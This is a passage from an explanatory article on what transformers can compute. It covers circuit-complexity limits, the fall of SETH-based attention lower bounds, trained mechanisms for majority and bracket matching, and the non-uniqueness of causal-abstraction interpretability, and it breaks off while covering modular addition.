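Whether TC0 and NC1 differ appears to be an open question in early December 2026, although AI systems settled many other questions in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results up to 7 October, includes proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the theorem that randomness adds nothing to computations with logarithmic memory, but it has no heading on TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), also from November, still calls TC0 ≠ NC1 a conjecture.

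A proof would have to rule out every fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Proving that P and NP differ would require showing, among much else, that no set of neural-network weights can solve a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends. Complexity theorists can prove strong limits when the gates are only AND, OR and NOT. In the classic example, cited in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), such a circuit of depth h needs at least 2 to the power of about N^(1/(h−1)) gates to compute the parity of N bits. With majority gates, parity becomes easy and that method of proof no longer works.

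Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, largely because decades of work have not produced a shallow circuit for an NC1-complete problem. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Barrington's theorem overturned a similar expectation. Many people had thought that a machine with a fixed number of states could not compute a majority vote, even with a polynomially long list of instructions.

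### What trained models learn to do

A fixed-depth transformer can still handle long lists by combining swaps in parallel. It can merge swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then merge the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. This method, called an associative scan, takes about log₂ n rounds for n swaps, which is 7 rounds for 100 swaps, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that transformers with depth proportional to log n can simulate any finite-state machine this way. If a round takes one layer, a model with 80 layers could in principle follow 2⁸⁰ swaps, more than a trillion trillion.

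So the theorem does not explain why a large model loses track after 50 swaps, and finding the cause requires experiments. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* likewise says of its own tests that the asymptotic bound does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to simulate many finite-state machines and found that ordinary training produces solutions with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. But these shortcuts were brittle and failed on inputs longer than those in training.

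In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained or fine-tuned language models to compose permutations, then probed the models' internal vectors and replaced some of them with vectors from other inputs. The models consistently learned one of two methods. The first resembles the associative scan that theorists had already constructed. The second starts with the permutation's parity, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. Knowing the parity narrows the 120 possible orders of five items to 60, and the model then finds the right one with a scan.

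Models that learned the plain scan generalised better and trained faster. Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer a model toward either method by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged the parity shortcut. This is better evidence than a good test score, because it lets us predict which mechanism a training procedure will produce. Finding a scan that doubles the stretch it covers in each layer also fits the theorem and does not contradict the conjecture, because such a scan fails once the list is too long for the number of layers.

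Learning the mechanism takes a lot of data, however. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues, who compared transformers and recurrent models on inputs like those in training. The transformers needed far more data as the number of states and the length of the input grew. What they learned from one length was almost no help with another, and sometimes made performance worse. These results don't depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, so they would still hold if someone found a shallow circuit for five objects.

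### More layers, blank tokens and written steps

The theorem applies to a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in a single pass. Three papers by Merrill and Sabharwal, published between 2023 and 2025, work out what happens when each restriction is relaxed. In the table of their results, "padding" means blank tokens appended to the input, and "polynomial" means growing like a power of the input length n.

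| Transformer | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth, single pass | Only problems in TC0 |
| Fixed depth, polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 |
| Depth proportional to log n | All finite-state tasks, including five objects |
| Polynomial padding, layers repeated about log n times | Exactly TC1, a class that contains NC1 |
| About n steps of chain of thought | All finite-state tasks, including five objects |
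| Polynomially many steps of chain of thought | Exactly P |

Padding the input with blank tokens does not by itself take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. The blank tokens let the model do more work in parallel, like extra gates at the same depth, so it can use the whole of TC0. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a padded transformer of fixed depth could therefore track permutations of five objects. The exact results for padding assume averaging hard attention.

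Letting depth grow with input length does help, as the associative scan shows. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths on finite-state tasks and found that the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theoretical requirement. In theory, width is a poor substitute for depth, because the width of a fixed-depth model would have to grow faster than any power of n to compensate (again assuming that the relevant complexity classes differ).

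Chain of thought lets a transformer use more steps instead of more layers. For five objects, the model writes the current order after each swap, and each step needs only the last order and the next swap. However, n swaps take n passes one after the other, whereas a scan needs only about log n rounds. Whether a model trained this way stays correct on sequences longer than those in its training depends on how it learns to find the next swap.

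P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a power of n. One half of the result for P is easy. Each pass through the transformer takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too. For the other half, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape of cells and a head that moves along it. Each token the transformer outputs records one step of the machine: the symbol written, the new internal state and the direction the head moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It averages the recorded moves to find the head's position, uses attention to find the last step at which the head was in that cell, and reads the symbol written at that step.

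Even the claim that chain of thought adds power depends on an unproved assumption. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) states that chain of thought strictly extends what transformers can express if TC0 ≠ NC1. If every problem in P had a TC0 circuit, a padded model could do in one pass anything it could do with written steps.

Other designs can avoid these limits. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that a suitable gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, can track any finite state even at fixed precision. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* uses the language model only to read events and adds a separate part to combine them, because a language model usually reads a single event correctly but makes mistakes when combining many. The paper calls the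 whole arrangement an "exact-state layer".

### One model or a family of models

The simulation above can run indefinitely if the number of steps is unlimited, which makes transformers Turing-complete in the theorem by Pérez and colleagues. This result may not apply to a product such as ChatGPT. A position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, raises the question of whether such claims concern one fixed model or a family of models that changes with the input.

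A fixed model that always picks the most probable token and has a context window of at most N tokens is not Turing-complete, whatever its weights. Its next token depends only on the tokens in that window, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows at most V^N full windows. If the model generates for long enough, a window must recur, and from then on the output repeats forever. A Turing machine with an unlimited tape has no such restriction.

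The same is true of a laptop, which has finite memory, yet people still call laptops general-purpose computers. When a laptop runs out of memory, someone can add more and run the same program. For a transformer, a longer window may need new position vectors, more precise numbers or different weights, and the result may be a different model that nobody has trained. A Turing-completeness proof is relevant to practice to the extent that it keeps the weights fixed as the window grows. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for P keeps them fixed but lets the precision of the numbers grow with log n, which is a small requirement because a million positions need only 20 bits.

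Other results do allow the model to change. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* cites a theorem that two-layer transformers with polynomially many steps can simulate any circuits of polynomial size. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called P/poly, which includes some that no computer can solve. One example is to decide, given a string of n ones, whether program n in a numbered list of all programs eventually halts. No single program can do this for every n. But the answer for each n is one bit, so a family of circuits with a separate circuit for each length can have the right answers built in. Nobody could construct that family, and a theorem that covers it can't be about the abilities of one model.

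### The hypothesis behind quadratic attention

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the input length. An input of 1,000 tokens requires a million scores, and an input of a million tokens requires a trillion. (The "Hallucination Stations" argument about false answers also starts from this running time.) Engineers have looked for faster ways to compute attention and for faster replacements. Two theorems by Josh Alman and co-authors would limit what they can find, but the theorems rest on an assumption that has since turned out to be false.

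*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) studies attention with query and key vectors whose dimension is proportional to log n. If the vectors' entries grow more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate the output in nearly linear time. If the entries can reach a multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can do so in time n^(2−δ) for any fixed δ above zero, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) considers the task of finding the most or the least similar pair among n documents. Transformers can do this, but under the same hypothesis no algorithm that runs much faster than n² can.

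The hypothesis is about satisfiability. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an OR of k variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The strong version (SETH) states that for every ε above zero there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the exponent cannot be reduced by the same fixed fraction for all k. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

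The link from formulas to attention goes through the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Given two lists of vectors of 0s and 1s, the question is whether some vector a in the first list and some b in the second have no 1 in the same place, so that a·b = 0. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example of the translation, with the formula

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

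The reduction splits the variables into two halves, the x's and the y's. Each assignment to one half becomes a vector with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every clause it leaves open. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). These vectors are orthogonal because no clause is open in both, so the two assignments together satisfy every clause. A formula with N variables produces two lists of about 2^(N/2) vectors each. Checking all pairs takes about 2^N steps, the same as exhaustive search. An algorithm whose running time grew as the list length to the power 1.9 instead of 2 would take only about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH.

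A vector can represent a document by recording which words the document contains. Two vectors are then orthogonal exactly when their documents have no word in common, so anything that finds the least similar pair of documents also solves Orthogonal Vectors.

A similar argument works for attention itself, if the numbers are allowed to be somewhat larger than in Alman and Song's theorem. The queries and keys are scaled so that the score for a and b is −4 ln n × (a·b), and each key has the value 1. One extra key has score −2 ln n and value 0. If some b is orthogonal to a, its term in the softmax is e⁰ = 1 and the extra key's term is 1/n², so the output for a is almost 1. If no b is orthogonal to a, the n ordinary terms add up to at most n × 1/n⁴ = 1/n³, and the output is below 1/n. Even a rough approximation of attention is therefore enough to determine whether an orthogonal pair exists.

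### How the hypothesis fell

In October 2026 AI systems refuted a series of such assumptions. The first two were relatives of SETH. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) showed how to decide in time n^1.9992 whether three of n integers add up to zero. The standard conjecture had been that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2 by a fixed amount. They wrote up and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One of them had already helped prove limits that rest on conjectures of this family, and has now helped refute several of those conjectures.

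Later that month OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic published its own. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k it solves k-SAT in a number of steps that is, apart from a polynomial factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n/√(log n) goes to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. People soon found simpler proofs, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

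The theorems that assumed SETH are still valid, since each has the form "if SETH, then attention needs nearly quadratic time". But with a false premise, they no longer establish a lower bound on that time. Nor does the failure of SETH imply that attention has a fast algorithm. The translation above turns a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors into a fast algorithm for k-SAT, and no known translation goes the other way. Fortnow makes the general point that the failure of such hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false.

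The quadratic limits therefore still have some support. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to solve Orthogonal Vectors faster, and that the conjecture that this problem needs nearly quadratic time is still open. The arguments about documents and about attention both start from Orthogonal Vectors, so that conjecture can serve directly as their premise. SETH used to be a reason to believe the conjecture, but it no longer is. The main evidence now is that nobody has found a much better algorithm, which was also the evidence for SETH.

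In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm there does anything other than try every assignment. The version with the best running time tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For the algorithm in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input on which either version helps. These figures apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, and a later one could still be useful.

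Anyone who took the theorems as engineering advice has lost the mathematical reason for expecting no shortcut. Yet at the input sizes people use, satisfiability is as hard as it was in September, and attention takes as much computation as it did then. This is possible because the hypothesis is asymptotic, so it can fail without changing anything at those sizes.

Researchers have begun to propose replacements. Bill Gasarch suggests in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that one could instead assume that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with N variables in time 2^(N^c). That would preserve many hardness results but not the one about attention, because even a nearly linear algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would take about 2^(N/2) steps on a formula with N variables. This is far more than 2^(N^c), so such an algorithm would not contradict the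 new assumption.

Zhou uses a stronger replacement, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2026. It covers formulas whose clauses lengthen in proportion to log N as the number of variables grows, whereas the guarantee for OpenAI's algorithm applies to a fixed clause length. The hypothesis states that no deterministic algorithm can make a fixed saving in the exponent on a particular family of such formulas. Zhou proves that it implies nearly quadratic limits for Orthogonal Vectors and for comparing two strings by edit distance. But the hypothesis is only months old, and few people have had time to try to disprove it.

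### A limit that needs no hypothesis

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved a different kind of limit in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023). In their task, the model receives a list of N whole numbers and must report for each one whether it belongs to a group whose sum is a multiple of some large M.

For groups of two, one attention head is enough. It represents each number x by the angle 2πx/M, using (cos, sin) of that angle as the query and (cos, −sin) as the key. The dot product for two numbers x and z is then cos(2π(x + z)/M), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when x + z is a multiple of M. Scaling up the scores concentrates attention on the partner.

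To detect groups of three, a single layer must grow with the input. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a set of items numbered from 2 upward, and want to know whether the sets overlap. They write a list that starts with the number 1. Alice appends the number i for each of her items, and Bob appends M − 1 − i for each of his. If M is large enough, the first number belongs to a group of three that sums to M exactly when some item i is in both sets, because 1 + i + (M − 1 − i) = M. The output at the first position of a one-layer transformer that detects such groups would therefore show whether the sets overlap.

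Each head there outputs a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Alice can compute her share of both sums and send them to Bob, who adds his own and finishes the calculation. With 32 heads, values of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, she sends 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, plus a few more for rounding. But if there are n possible items, no method can settle the question in every case with fewer than n bits of communication. So with more than roughly 66,000 possible items, a layer of this size gets some list wrong, whatever its weights are and however large the feed-forward part after it is.

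This proof relies on counting bits, as the argument about recurrent networks and Index Lookup did, so no algorithm can overturn it. In October 2026 a faster algorithm disproved the n² conjecture for the same problem, finding three numbers that add up to zero, but it did not change the bound on one-layer transformers. The bound also takes effect at input lengths that current models accept. However, it covers only a single layer. In a second layer, what Alice would have to send depends on Bob's numbers, because attention has already mixed the two sets, so the simple exchange no longer works. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky offer only a conjecture for deeper transformers.

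## Majority and matching brackets: trained models that differ from the constructions

Training may produce weights that differ from a theorist's construction and work just as well. Researchers have compared trained models with the constructions for majority and for matching brackets, and on both tasks the trained models mostly differed from them.

### Counting votes with one attention head

Transformers learn majority, whether more than half the bits in a string are 1, much more readily than parity. In 2022 Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that one layer with averaging hard attention can compute majority. Their construction sets all the query and key weights to zero, so every attention score is zero and every position gets the same attention weight. The head outputs the fraction of 1s, and a classifier outputs "yes" if this is above 0.5. For 10110, each position has an attention weight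 of 0.2, so the head outputs 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the answer is yes.

*What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, a 2026 forum post, reports on tiny trained models with one attention head, no feed-forward part and no position information. Each model represents each token by a single number and averages the head's outputs over all positions before classifying. Two numbers describe everything the head does: the attention score between equal bits and the score between different bits. Both are zero in the construction. Ten models trained with softmax attention from different random starts all ended near +0.55 for equal bits and −0.55 for different ones.

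The trained head therefore makes each bit attend mainly to bits like itself. In 10110, each 1 puts 82% of its attention on the three 1s, while each 0 puts 33% on them. The attention on 1s averages 0.62 over the five positions, slightly further from the threshold than the construction's 0.60.

The post leaves open why the gap between the two scores settles at about 1.10. One possible reason is that this gap makes close votes easiest to tell apart. For a gap of Δ, let p = e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ), which is the share of attention that a 1 gives to other 1s when the vote is tied. Near a tie, the head multiplies the distance from 0.5 by

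(2p − 1) + 4p(1 − p)

This is 1 for uniform attention. Its maximum is 1.25, at p = 3/4, which corresponds to Δ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Success also depended on the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. With Adam, all ten models trained on 11-bit strings were perfect on strings of 301 bits. With plain gradient descent, the same model did no better than chance. A larger model, with 1,024 numbers per token instead of one, reached about 95% accuracy with gradient descent but never generalised. AdamW, a variant of Adam, worked well on small models, but six of ten runs failed at 1,024 numbers per token. Training with averaging hard attention, the kind the construction assumes, succeeded in only about half the runs. More data made this training reliable, but it still did not lead to uniform attention.

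Strings of even length can be tied, and the post labels ties "no". Mean accuracy was 95.8% with no ties in the training strings, 70.9% with about 22% ties, and 54.5%, close to chance, with 30%. The post treats ties as undefined inputs that disrupt learning, but "more than half" does define the answer for a tie. Fitting that answer pushes the threshold above 0.5. A threshold that separates six 1s out of 12 from seven will misclassify narrow majorities in longer strings, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

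These results come from one forum post about a model far smaller than any in practical use, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models. The model is small enough that its mechanism is fully understood, and that mechanism is not the published construction.

### The expected stack

A string of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. For example, "{()}" is balanced and "({)}" is not. The balanced strings form a Dyck language. The textbook way to check a string is to put each opening bracket on top of a stack and remove it when its partner arrives. The height of the stack is the depth. Many studies cap the depth, since people rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep.

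The model sees the beginning of a balanced string and predicts the next bracket. After "{()()", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", because "{" is the last unmatched opening bracket. One might expect a trained model to put most of its attention on that opening bracket, a pattern researchers call stack-like.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, gave a construction with this pattern. The first layer counts depth by giving opening brackets +1 and closing brackets −1 and averaging over the text so far. After "{()()" the average is 1/5, which at position 5 means a depth of 1. The second layer uses the depths to find the matching opening bracket.

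Experiments seemed to agree with the theory on how transformers match brackets. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained transformers on brackets and judged the attention maps compatible with a stack. Their models needed an extra symbol at the start of the text to generalise to longer strings.

### What every perfect model must satisfy

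In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked what all successful solutions have in common. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. This assumption makes their result stronger, because a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

Their argument starts from the fact that a matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next. Suppose the second layer is at a closing bracket q. Let s(q, a) be the attention score that q gives to bracket a, and let v_a be the value of a, adjusted for the mean that layer normalisation subtracts. Apart from a common divisor, a contributes e^s(q, a) v_a to the output. For a matched pair a and b, the claim is that the contributions cancel:

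e^s(q, a) v_a + e^s(q, b) v_b = 0

To prove this, we insert the same matched pair β times into a text that contains some unmatched brackets. If the pair's contributions add up to some vector w instead of zero, the output becomes v + βw, where v comes from the rest of the text. Layer normalisation then rescales this vector to a fixed length, so as β grows, the result approaches the direction of w and the contribution of v shrinks to zero. Only v contained information about which bracket is still open, so the model can no longer choose between ")" and "}". A model that predicts perfectly at every length must therefore have w = 0. The proof resembles the pumping lemma, which is used to show the limits of finite-state machines by repeating part of a string.

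The cancellation requires the two values to point in opposite directions, and it fixes the difference between the scores:

s(q, a) − s(q, b) = ln(|v_b| / |v_a|)

The right-hand side does not depend on q, so this difference must be the same at every closing bracket. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also proved a converse, that a model meeting the condition can predict perfectly if it has suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward part.

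The condition compares only the two members of a pair, so it allows many attention patterns. A model could give the innermost pairs a hundred times as much attention as the outermost ones, even after the inner pairs have closed and no longer matter. Uniform attention also satisfies the condition, because every score difference is zero. It can match brackets if each opening bracket has a value that encodes its type and depth, and its partner has the negative of that value. For "{()()", the values of the two inner pairs cancel and only the value of "{" remains. The feed-forward part can then use that value to determine the type of bracket to close.

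This model solves the task, but its attention map would show equal weights everywhere and give no information about brackets. Like the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, it needs a starting symbol. Without one, uniform attention gives the same average for a text and for that text written twice.

The perfect solution requires layer normalisation to magnify arbitrarily small signals, the same idealisation that made Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer confident. Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for models trained on strings of limited length, in which a matched pair may have a small effect that shrinks as the length grows. However, with two types of bracket and an even chance of opening or closing, this version assumes a loss within 10⁻⁴⁸ of the optimum at length 40. No real training run comes near that, so only experiments can show whether the result describes trained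 models.

### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and nesting at most four deep. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Their attention maps were typically not stack-like, and they varied with the random initialization, the learning rate and the position information.

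To measure this, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starts and compared the attention maps on one 16-bracket string. The sum of squared differences between two maps averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for pairs of random maps. Models that did the same task equally well therefore had attention maps that differed almost as much as random ones.

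The variation dropped to 0.24 in models whose first layer supplied only type and depth in a simple code. The theorem covers this setting, so the freedom it allows is not a good guide to how much trained models vary. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraints on these models steer training toward similar solutions. Even so, different codes for type and depth led to different maps, most of which were not stack-like.

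The balance condition was more useful than the maps for predicting performance. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the model's output on a string and its output on the same string preceded by several nested, fully matched pairs. Models trained with the penalty violated the condition less and generalised better to long strings. The theory predicted this improvement, though the penalty might also help in other ways, since it directly trains the model to ignore irrelevant text.

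An attention map can also look meaningful when it is not. In another experiment, transformers learned to copy a string of brackets, and a four-layer model did so with over 96% accuracy. Some heads attended neatly to closing brackets or to one type of bracket, patterns unrelated to copying. The model can copy without any attention between positions, because the residual stream carries each token through the layers.

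Wen and colleagues used a pruning argument to show that inspecting a weight matrix on its own has a similar problem. Setting some weights to zero in a large transformer with random weights is enough, with high probability, to approximate any given smaller transformer with bounded weights. The proof uses half of the large network's layers to imitate the smaller transformer and prunes the other half until they do almost nothing. These idle layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any chosen weight matrix, one can prune the large network into two models that do different things but have exactly the same entries in that matrix.

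The theorem rules out a general method that identifies a transformer's function from one matrix. But the pruned networks are artificial, and the theorem does not imply that matrices in ordinary trained models are uninformative. An attention map is also incomplete because it shows how much weight each position gets, but not the values that the head averages or what later parts of the model do with the result. Wen and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict mechanistic interpretability that studies a whole circuit.

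### Many explanations for one small network

Studying the whole network does not always identify one algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One was a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, the parity of two bits. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation should determine which gates the network uses and where they are.

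They first searched for circuits, here in the interpretability sense of parts of the network that can do the task alone. They found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Then they worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for each in the network. A part of the network counted as a match only if it responded correctly to interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

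Some of these explanations differ only in which neurons they assign to the same gate, so the totals overstate the number of different algorithms. Still, explanations with different algorithms passed every test, including interventions. Increasing the network's size from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

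These networks are not transformers, and exhaustive search is impossible in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

### When the mapping does the work

The intervention test in these experiments comes from causal abstraction, a theory that defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task on four objects, where the first two form one pair and the last two form another. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects are equal within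 both pairs or within neither.

The proposed algorithm computes two variables: L is true if the first two symbols are equal, and R is true if the last two are equal. It answers yes if L and R agree. For the input A A B B, both are true, so the answer is yes. For C D E E, L is false. Copying this value of L into the run on A A B B makes L and R disagree, which changes the algorithm's answer to no. The experimenter copies the corresponding activity between two runs of the network and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

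The corresponding activity is rarely in a single neuron, so researchers train a map that describes a layer's vector in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and convert the result back. On the four-object task, Geiger and co-workers had earlier found no match using the neurons directly, but rotating the layer's coordinates was enough to find one.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is trivial if any reversible map is allowed. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer's vector still identifies the input and that every possible answer can be produced from some vector in each layer. A complicated enough map can then, in effect, do the computing that the explanation credits to the network. It can relabel the vectors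 so that one coordinate holds whatever variable the algorithm needs, and it can send each swapped state to a vector that gives the required answer.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A powerful non-linear map matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models from the Pythia family almost perfectly, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

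### Restricting the maps, and other replies

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Many interpretability researchers already assume that networks store information linearly, and the experiments just described give this some support. But some networks store information in other ways, and a search limited to linear maps could miss that information.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The number b controls the verb, which is plural if b is positive. For every singular subject, b is −1. A linear map can describe the layer by u = a and w = b − a. For "the man", u = −1 and w = 0. If we replace u with 1, its value in a sentence about a woman, and translate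 back, we get b = w + u = 1, and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map defines w as b − a.

They found a plausible-looking case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The hypothesis was that the model has a variable for carrying a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this effect, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Yet removing the two dimensions identified with this map lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use those dimensions to carry.

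Another option is to accept several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation is only meant to help predict or control a network, it may not need to be unique. This is less reassuring for a language model, because two explanations may agree on every input tested and disagree on others.

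Researchers may still be able to tell whether two models work in the same way without identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. They tested this on 600 transformers built to run six known algorithms, each of which checks whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those and the algorithms that count. Such a test would be useful where training produces more than one algorithm, as it does for modular addition. On language models, though, the method relied on published circuits to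 decide which parts were safe to alter, so any doubt about whether those circuits are correct also applies to its results.

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and keep the broad definition of implementation, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a model will do on untried inputs, so an explanation should be judged by how well it predicts that behavior. They think the right limits on the map depend on the system and on what the explanation is for.

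This standard can expose some of the trivial matches. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked on new sentences with the same names, but the match broke down on sentences with different names. A test on held-out data is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the new inputs differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

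## Modular addition: several learned algorithms and a theorem about their common features

On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because the count starts again at 12. Modular addition works the same way with any number p in place of 12. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1. Researchers usually choose a prime p, such as 59 or 113.

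Theory allowed many solutions for matching brackets, and training produced many. For modular addition, a theorem shows that the best solution in a simple network must have certain features. Many trained networks, including transformers, have the same kind of features, but researchers still disagree about how the networks use them.

### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind and found that test accuracy often rose sharply long after the networks had fitted their training examples perfectly. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

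Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied modular addition in a one-layer transformer with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% at around 10,000 passes.

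The delay depends on regularisation and the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any form of regularisation it did not happen. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

### Addition by rotation

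Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, which is 51.4° past a full turn, the position of 1.

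The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each angle, and the network combines them through two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

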